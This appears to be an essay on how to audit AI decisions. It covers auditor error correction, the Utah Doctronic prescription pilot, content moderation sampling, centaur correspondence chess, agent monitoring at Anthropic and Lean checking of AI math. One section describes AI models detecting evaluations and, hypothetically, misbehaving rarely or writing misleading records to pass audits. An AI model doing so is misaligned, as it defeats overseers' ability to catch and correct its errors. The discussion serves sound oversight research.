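Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and an auditor catches 80% of its errors but wrongly flags 5% of its sound decisions. In 10,000 cases, she flags 80 of the 100 errors and 495 of the 9,900 sound decisions. Only about 14% of her 575 flags are real errors. If her employer treated every flag as an error, it would put the AI's error rate at 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate.

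With a veto over every case, she would correct 80 decisions and spoil up to 495. As an auditor she can still be useful, because her employer can allow for her mistakes. If f is the share of cases she flags, s the share of errors she catches and b the share of sound decisions she wrongly flags, then

error rate = (f − b) / (s − b).

The corrected rate here is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

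It works only if she flags errors more readily than sound decisions, if the sample is random, and if s and b describe her performance on the cases in this audit. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If b is really 5% but her employer believes it is 4.5%, the formula gives an error rate of 1.7%. If the employer believes it is 5.5%, the formula gives 0.3%, and at 6% it gives a negative rate. Measuring b to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 decisions already known to be sound.

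Her mistakes also mean that the audit needs more checks. A perfect auditor could estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point with about 1,500 checks, but this auditor needs about 15,000, even if her employer knows s and b exactly.

It is usually cheaper to have a panel of specialists re-examine every flag. If the panel is reliable, it will confirm 80 of the 575, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives 100 errors in 10,000 cases. This calculation doesn't need the false-flag rate. A mistake about the catch rate now has a limited effect, since assuming 70% instead of 80% would give 114 errors instead of 100. But the panel has to be better than the auditor at telling who is right, and in fields where AI outperforms specialists such a panel may not exist. The hospital would then have to rely on patients' later outcomes or on laboratory tests.

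### Keeping the auditor alert

Auditors are likely to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. An auditor who caught 93% of errors in training, where half the cases were wrong, might catch 70% at work. If her employer estimated the total number of errors by dividing her confirmed finds by 93%, it would report about 75 errors for every 100 that occurred.

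Planted test cases help with both problems. Airports have long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. An audit can similarly include decisions known to be wrong. Suppose the auditor's monthly batch of 1,000 decisions contains 10 real errors, and her employer adds 50 planted ones. The share of wrong decisions rises from 1% to nearly 6%. If she catches 40 of the 50, her employer can also roughly estimate her catch rate under working conditions at 80%, with an interval from 66% to 90%.

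Planted errors may make people object to sound answers too often, as they could in Yin and colleagues' pay scheme, but in an audit each extra false flag leads only to a second look. The employer must remove the planted cases before calculating the AI's error rate and make sure that no planted prescription reaches a pharmacy.

The bigger weakness is that people can only plant errors they have thought of. An auditor may catch every planted overdose and still miss a new kind of mistake, so her catch rate on planted errors probably overestimates her catch rate on real ones. Planting real errors that were discovered in some other way, such as through a patient's complaint, can narrow the gap.

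### Systems that behave differently when checked

Everything so far assumes that the AI treats a checked case like any other. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. An AI model might do something similar without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could.

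Auditors can draw the sample after the AI has made its decisions. The AI then can't predict which cases they will check, so it would have to behave well on all of them to be sure of not being caught. This prevents it from behaving well only when checked, as Volkswagen's cars did when they cut their emissions during tests. But a misaligned model could still misbehave so rarely that a sample would almost never include a bad decision. It could also write records that make a bad decision look sound, so that an auditor who checked the case would approve it.

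A good record from a trial period is weak evidence of how a model will behave in normal use if the model can distinguish the two. After any substantial update to any model, the count of checks that found no errors has to restart from zero.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service run by Doctronic. The patient answers some questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The state suspended some of its rules so the company could test the service. Fortune (2026) reported that no doctor was required, but the plan is to withdraw doctors in stages.

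The sampling rule is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to a doctor.

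Later accounts of the rule differ. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before leaving the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

A total of 250 checks with no errors would put the overall error rate below 1.2%. If those checks were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would get about 28, and the error rate in any one class could still be 10%. With 250 error-free checks in every class, the 1.2% limit would apply to each class separately. This stricter version is much better because heart drugs and allergy tablets carry very different risks.

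The state published results for the first five months in May. They come from the first phase, when doctors still approved every renewal, so they describe a final veto and not yet a sampling audit:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests where the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor approved | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or a second doctor approved | 97% |
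| Requests that the AI passed to a doctor | 28% |
| Of those, cases where the doctor agreed this was necessary | 69% |

In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed these cases and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them. Rechecking objections is sensible, because many flags are false when errors are rare. But this second review could only raise the AI's agreement rate, because it left out the cases the first doctor had approved, about 910 of every 1,000 recommended renewals. Any errors the first doctor missed in those cases still count as agreement. Having a second doctor review a random 100 of them would show how much of the 97% agreement rate comes from missed errors.

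The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports, in slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging if the aim is to match an ordinary doctor, but agreement is too imprecise a measure to detect small error rates. If two competent doctors differ on several renewals in every hundred, their disagreements will hide an AI fault that affects one in a hundred.

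Doctors and AI can also agree because neither has seen the relevant fact. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, needs regular blood tests, and the AI's questions are meant to cover whether the patient has had them. But a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, notes that public documents don't show that the system can see the results, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An auditor who reads the same file will miss the same mistake. A programme that samples only a few hundred patients could fetch their blood tests and telephone them, which would be harder for one that reviews every renewal.

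Utah journalists obtained more recent figures, covering January to September, which the radio station KUER published in October. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If the reviewers saw every renewal the AI completed, the rate is more than 2%, and the lower end of the interval is a little over 1%. The company says there have been no adverse events. Even if none went undetected, fewer than 600 renewals are too few to rule out a rate of one in 200.

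The severity of the disagreements matters as much as their number. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that the company had graded them as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses. The state has since removed one drug from the list, which is the kind of correction an audit should lead to.

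The third phase will produce much less information unless the service grows. Patients made about 257 requests a month in the first nine months, so at that pace a monthly 10% sample would contain about 26. If 1% of the AI's decisions were wrong, a month's sample would include no errors 77% of the time. Even a year of samples with no errors would only put the error rate below about 1%. A fixed minimum, such as 300 checks a quarter, would suit a small programme better than a percentage, but at the present volume it would mean checking more than a third of requests.

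The agreement also provides for an AI model to review every interaction. If that model were used alone, no person would be checking either AI. But doctors could check a random sample of the second model's verdicts and use prediction-powered inference to correct its count, which would make a small number of human checks more informative.

### When the results should stop a programme

An audit is of little use if nobody acts on it. The Utah office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state won't be able to give that reason in the third phase, when it will rely on random sampling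 and its power to modify or cancel the pilot if the service misses its safety benchmarks.

The agreement's section on case review lists those benchmarks, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Without one, a disappointing result can always be treated as a reason to collect more data. A clear rule might suspend renewals of a drug after two confirmed dangerous errors, or whenever the upper limit on the error rate for that drug exceeds 2%.

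The audit can also lead a company to accept more risk. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office said it was in no hurry for that change. If the company makes it, the additional approvals will be in cases that the earlier version would have passed to doctors as doubtful, so the 97% figure won't apply to them.

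### Sampling in content moderation

Online platforms have used sampling for longer and on a far larger scale. YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of videos to estimate what share of views goes to videos that break its rules. In 2021 it put the figure for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%. Meta publishes similar estimates for Facebook and Instagram. Counting views instead of videos is a form of risk weighting, because a harmful video matters more when more people watch it.

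At such low rates, the result depends heavily on the reviewers. If they wrongly marked one acceptable video in a thousand as a violation, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, more than half the published figure. Moderators often disagree about borderline posts, as those on Reddit did, so a small year-to-year change in the rate may reflect a change in how reviewers interpret the rules.

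YouTube's figure covers harmful videos that reached viewers. It doesn't measure how often the AI removes acceptable videos, which would require a separate sample of removals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which gives outsiders at least a starting point for comparison.

### The person whose case nobody checked

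Suppose an AI renews 100,000 prescriptions and 1% of the renewals are wrong. Doctors check a random tenth and catch 80% of the errors in it. They will find about 80 of the 1,000 errors and can estimate the total quite well. The other 920 patients still have the wrong prescription. A monthly review may also come too late for some of the 80, who could have been taking the drug for weeks.

Tracing errors to their cause can help some of the others. If 30 of the 80 errors involve the same drug, the company can contact everyone who renewed it. It can't do this for errors without a common pattern, such as one caused by a change in a single patient's health. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. Sampling would restore that chance for at most one patient in ten.

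Patients therefore need a way to have a person review their own case. The Utah agreement lets them ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. Under the Digital Services Act, users of most online platforms can complain about a removal, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. These rights help people who suspect a mistake, but someone who hasn't noticed that their blood pressure tablets have become unsuitable may have no reason to ask.

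It is also unclear who is legally responsible for the harm. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the service's terms of use cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

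The company could even use a good error rate against an injured patient by citing it as proof of reasonable care. To show that her own renewal was careless, she would need to know what the AI asked and how it decided. Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, but the agreement exempts its AI from the telehealth rule that would require keeping a medical record and giving her access to it.

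## Competition records: correspondence chess

Chess games have undisputed results, whereas auditors can disagree about which decisions were wrong. Chess also has decades of records from before and after machines became better than people. In the 2000s, teams of people and engines (chess-playing programs) won tournaments that engines could also enter alone. Today the best players who use engines draw nearly every game against one another, so it is very hard to tell whether the person still adds anything.

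### Freestyle teams

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he introduced advanced chess, in which each player may consult an engine during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov describes the aim as combining the best of human and machine play. The engine would calculate the tactics, and the person would supply the long-term plan.

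Freestyle chess went further and let teams use as many people and engines as they liked. The largest series consisted of eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, with 60 to 90 minutes per player plus a few seconds for each move. People, engines and mixed teams, known as centaurs, could all enter. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently finished first, although engines were already stronger than any person. But a winning team may have had faster computers or several engines, so first place doesn't show that human judgment made the difference.

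Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compares 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Many freestyle teams had used the engine Rybka, so Regan analysed the games with a newer, unrelated engine, Stockfish 4, to avoid favouring those teams.

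Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 best performances as measured by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. They did "not quite break even" with the engines on the other two measures, which tracked how much worse players' moves were than Stockfish's. One used the raw difference, and the other adjusted for players making larger errors when one side is well ahead.

A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still trail on the other measures if its remaining moves are worse. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the others, while an engine matches it on 60 and loses a twentieth on each of the others. The team has lost the equivalent of three pawns and the engine two. Error size is the better guide to who played well, because a trivial difference lowers the match rate as much as a blunder does.

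The engines also had more time. Those with the smallest errors came mostly from a series of matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, compared with about 70 to 110 minutes in the freestyle events. Regan's results therefore suggest that centaurs and engines were close in those years, but they can't show what the human partner contributed, because Regan did not compare the same engine with and without one.

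Ordinary chess skill seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Shoresh and Loewenstein report that Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared players' results in human tournaments with their results as centaurs and found no correspondence. One explanation is that successful centaurs were good at choosing and configuring engines.

### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have far more time. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its *World Championship 29 Final* gives each player 50 days for every ten moves. A player can run several engines for days, look up an opponent's earlier games and study books on the opening.

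The records of the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, go back to the first world championship. The last row of the table comes from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), an official ICCF document.

| World championship final | Share of games that ended in a draw |
|---|---|
| 1st, 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 13th, 1989–1998 | 49% |
| 22nd, 2007–2010 | 59% |
| 26th, 2010–2015 | 82% |
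| 30th, 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 93% |

The only wins in the 33rd final were the ten awarded to opponents of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Those ten players had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. In August 2026, Tani wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws.

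Engines probably don't explain the whole increase in draws, since better human play also produces more of them. Players had no engine at the board in the 1886 world championship match or in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) points out that 75% of the 1886 games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's matches.

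### How a champion won

Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, used to win by finding plans that were too long for engines to evaluate. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a position in which a specialist book recommended castling. The engines of the time also recommended it, because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards realised that Black could then block the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and won a different endgame.

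In a 2017 game, he prepared a bishop move that appeared to lose a piece. People had overlooked it, as had engines that searched only a few moves ahead. Edwards calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed", which fairly describes what a centaur was supposed to do.

That approach failed in his game against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final that began in 2020. He had a four-step plan to make Black push a pawn forward until the position collapsed. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn had advanced one square. Forcing it to advance again would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules, so he tried something else and drew.

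Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from a clerical error, as his opponent seems to have entered the wrong move. The other, according to a column in The Spectator, was against a player who apparently forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions. By the column's count, the remaining 120 games included one ordinary win, by Osipov. So one player with an engine could still beat another, but the result doesn't show whether Osipov won because of his own ideas, a faster computer or a careless opponent.

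Edwards blames the loss of winning chances on engines that use neural networks, which he says replaced the older kind in about two years. The change seems to have been more gradual, since the share of draws had already reached 93% in the final that ended in 2019. He also chose the example games himself, and an engine with more time might have found some of the same moves.

### Trying to make draws count

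The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel has campaigned for years to change the scoring. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, found that 82.3% of 1,512 games in recent world championship events had ended in draws. He proposed giving three quarters of a point to a player who stalemated the opponent or finished with a bishop or knight against a bare king. He expected this to turn about one draw in ten into a partial win.

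*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by November 2025, draws made up about 98% of games in many tournaments. That month, 13 strong players began a 78-game tournament to test a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and a draw with equal material scores 2–2. One reader objected that players would stop sacrificing pieces to attack, since a sacrifice that led only to a draw would now earn them fewer points.

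Such a system may spread out the players' scores, but the differences won't necessarily reflect human skill rather than engine strength. Nickel conceded in 2015 that programmers could adapt engines to new scoring rules. If they did, the extra points might go to whoever had the best-adapted engine.

The ICCF has also tried openings chosen in advance to give one side an advantage. In the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), a participant welcomes a tournament in which "99% of the games will not be draws". But if the side with the advantage nearly always wins, two players who each play that side once will still finish level.

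### Did people become a drag on engines?

People often say that by about 2017, human partners were making engines play worse. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes a well-known version of this claim from the writer Gwern Branwen, who said that the centaur era "lasted barely a decade" and that the person had become a liability. Gwern argues that engines were bound to keep improving, but he doesn't cite a contest between centaurs and engines.

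In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) plausibly argue that human intervention is an "asymmetric error channel" when the machine is far stronger, because the person has few chances to improve a move and many to spoil one. The same reasoning applies to overriding AI advice in general. They add that people may still be useful at a higher level, such as choosing engines and deciding what to analyse.

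Direct evidence is scarce. Regan's comparison covers freestyle games only up to 2008. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that measured complementarity. A 2021 forum discussion, *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?*, contains informed opinions but no match results. One correspondence master expected the champion to beat an engine playing alone, and another participant said that openings in which engines go wrong had become rare but still existed.

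The draws limit how much harm people can be doing at the top level. The 126 draws in the 33rd final gave players 252 chances to lose through bad judgment, and nobody did. By the rule of three, the rate of such losses is probably below about 1.2%. But finalists may achieve this by seldom departing from the engine's advice, and a player who only copies the engine neither improves nor worsens its play. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, another forum discussion, a player complains about newcomers who "just parrot engine moves".

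Frequent draws can also make a real human contribution hard to detect. Suppose a person's ideas lead a centaur to win 1.5% of its games against an engine, lose 0.5% and draw the other 98%. A match would need about 1,600 games, roughly as many as in 12 world championship finals, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this advantage from luck. Both sides would also need equal computers and equal time, or the result might only reflect better hardware.

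It is therefore reasonable to infer that human involvement was making results worse by 2017, but nobody has clearly confirmed it. The same caution applies to the chess analogy in the debate about doctors.

### What a weaker partner could still add

Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to ask whether a weaker, human-like player still has good moves to offer. They paired Maia, a model trained to imitate human players, with Leela, a neural network that learned by playing against itself. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The researchers scored 1,000 games for each pair against a version of Stockfish, with 1 for a win and half a point for a draw. These are the average scores when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

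| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| An expert engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| An oracle that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The expert achieved only a small part of the possible gain, although its strongest version would have scored 0.94 if it had played its own moves. It judged each suggestion as if an expert would play the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to continue. A person can make the same mistake by steering an engine into a position that neither of them knows how to play.

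The trained manager's input included the board position but not the suggested moves. It learned which kinds of position suited each partner. No single familiar feature, such as the number of pieces left, explained its choices, so what it learned is harder to turn into advice for people.

The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions, while also strengthening the opponent. The expert and the trained manager both improved on Leela alone when the gap between the partners was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still gained a good deal there, and it chose Maia's move sparingly, so the weaker partner seems to help in a few important decisions that are hard to identify. The difference between the oracle and the managers resembles the difference between perfect and real routing in the studies of people checking AI output.

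But the oracle's result probably overstates the value of Maia's suggestions, because the oracle could test both moves against a model of the actual opponent. Anyone who could do that would benefit from a second option, even one chosen without special insight. The experiment also involved no people, and Leela and Maia each chose moves without searching ahead. A correspondence player has a much stronger engine and days to think.

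### How chess differs from other work

Chess is in some ways a hard test for human judgment. The person and the engine see the same board, so the person has no relevant facts that the engine lacks. The rules also fix the aim, whereas a doctor may have to find out whether a patient would accept more pain for a longer life. People who have private information or know what someone wants could therefore remain useful for longer than chess players did.

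In other ways, chess gives people an unusually good chance to improve on the engines' advice. Correspondence players can spend days on a move and check their ideas with several engines, and many have years of experience with them. If they can no longer show a clear gain with these advantages, hospitals shouldn't assume that a quick review by a doctor, who may have ten minutes, will produce one.

Chess also differs from most work in that better judgment brings no extra reward once both sides play well enough to draw. In medicine, a small difference in treatment can still help or harm a patient, even when it is too small for the hospital to notice. Without an undisputed result for each decision, a hospital could also take years to discover that its doctors' overrides of AI advice had stopped helping.

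Even a clear score shows only the weaknesses that opponents exploit. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite an experiment in the board game Go, in which researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman one. The new program won by exploiting a blind spot in its opponent, but people could easily beat the new program.

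## Workplace evidence from software, AI research and mathematics

Correspondence chess players have days to examine each move an engine suggests. Programmers and AI researchers often don't have time to read what AI produces, so they set goals, look at results and step in when something seems wrong. Mathematicians also receive more AI output than they can read, but a computer can check much of it.

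### How much of the work AI does

Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share passed 90% in September, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

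These figures don't show who made the decisions, since a programmer could specify every detail and have Claude only type the code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore also estimates how much research and development Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

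IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them by category. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. If Claude overrates its own role, the 26% is too high, and having people rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks would show by how much.

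Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. The independent evaluator METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

People still seem to do much of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This may be because experts give better instructions, or because they bring different kinds of tasks.

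### Approving what agents do

An AI agent that can run commands and change files may ask its user for permission first. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. That could mean people approve requests without reading them, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need to know how many of the harmful requests people reject, which an overall approval rate doesn't show.

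Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening, which may be a better use of their attention. The figures don't show whether they intervened at the right moments.

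At Anthropic, AI does most of the monitoring of AI agents. According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review roughly the 50 with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000.

If the monitor ranks cases well, this is a sensible way to use a few reviewers. But only random checks could show how many problems the monitor misses.

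### Fewer comments per line of code

Programmers have traditionally learned about one another's code by reviewing it before it becomes part of a shared project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measures how this has changed in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

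Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in 2024. But their comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half. The published counts also allow a comparison of comments per change:

| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
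|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline in comments per line came from changes getting much longer. Reviewers comment about as often on changes with detected AI use as on those without.

Some accounts submit very large numbers of changes, often with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in projects that were active throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so part of the fall comes from the addition of newer projects to the data.

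Fewer comments don't prove that people understand less, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say. The extra lines may include tests or automatically generated files that need little discussion, and AI reviewers may have removed the obvious mistakes first. The "no AI detected" group also contains some AI-written code, because several tools leave no trace. Companies' private projects may also differ. Still, Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

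### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work that Claude "led" and still not understand it. They propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts examine the people responsible for a piece of AI research. Unlike the sampling audits described earlier, which test an AI's decisions, comprehension audits test whether anyone can explain those decisions.

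1. **Selection.** Auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. It may include the work of hundreds of agents. They choose some contributions because of their importance or because of warning signs such as a drop in review comments, and ideally others at random.
2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, results and records before telling the team. They then schedule a meeting at short notice, so that people can't learn the material just for the audit.
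3. **Oral examination.** For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what it built, why, and how it could fail. People may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. Each important question needs an adequate answer from at least one person on the team.
4. **Grading.** The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the research process. It needs good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. For the inner workings of AI models, which nobody fully understands, the auditors expect only limited knowledge.
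5. **Halt on failure.** If the team fails, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures cost the unit its right to release systems and force it to withdraw affected ones. Teams can appeal, but the halt normally stays in force meanwhile.

An invented example shows why follow-up questions matter. A team builds software that tests different versions of a model and promotes the best. The leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes tests that end early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software fills in the missing scores with typical values, so a version could be promoted without finishing its tests. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

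In another invented case, an engineer can't explain an odd test result. He repeated the test, got a normal result and used that one. His reasoning was poor, but he knows what he did and admits that he can't justify leaving out the first result. He passes, with advice to be more rigorous. People can therefore pass if they understand their work, even if they did it badly.

### Cost, and whether understanding can keep pace

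A trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time spent introducing the auditors to the company. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily manage. Finding enough experts who don't depend on the company for income or access may be harder.

The larger burden is the time people need to understand the work. Suppose a programmer who used to write 6,000 lines a quarter now contributes 45 times as much with AI. At 300 lines an hour, reading all 270,000 lines would take 900 hours, but a quarter has only about 520 working hours. To understand all the code, she would have to produce less or find a way to understand some of it without reading it.

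People can understand large systems without reading every line. Managers rely on designs, tests and explanations from colleagues, and the audit is meant for a team that shares the knowledge. But the leader in the first example understood the design and was still wrong about a detail that determined which model won. If people learn about the code mainly from an AI's summary, they may confidently repeat its mistakes. Strict audits would therefore slow AI development to the speed at which people can understand it.

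Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition will tempt companies to weaken the audits, and think the best protection is rules that bind every company. Some researchers want to automate AI research without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is safe enough. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove people, but it doesn't show that people who understand a system will catch its faults.

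Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might itself make people more careful. If every team in a trial passed, the teams might have understood their work, or the examination might have been too easy. The auditors could check by also examining people who had read only an AI's summary of a project. If those people passed too, the examination would be too easy.

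### Checking mathematics without following the proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

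OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had come with code in Lean, the proof-checking language. About 45% of the 722 did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean.

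Mathematicians already had to trust results they hadn't checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". The proof assistant Lean removes much of it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version of a statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, means the same thing as the original.

Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version about "natural numbers" looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although it is false and so has no proof. The opposite mistake, which makes a statement trivially true, is more dangerous. If a theorem is about shapes with a certain property, and the code defines the property so that no shape can have it, Lean will accept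 an easy proof that establishes nothing about the intended shapes.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think that the computer had confirmed the main result.

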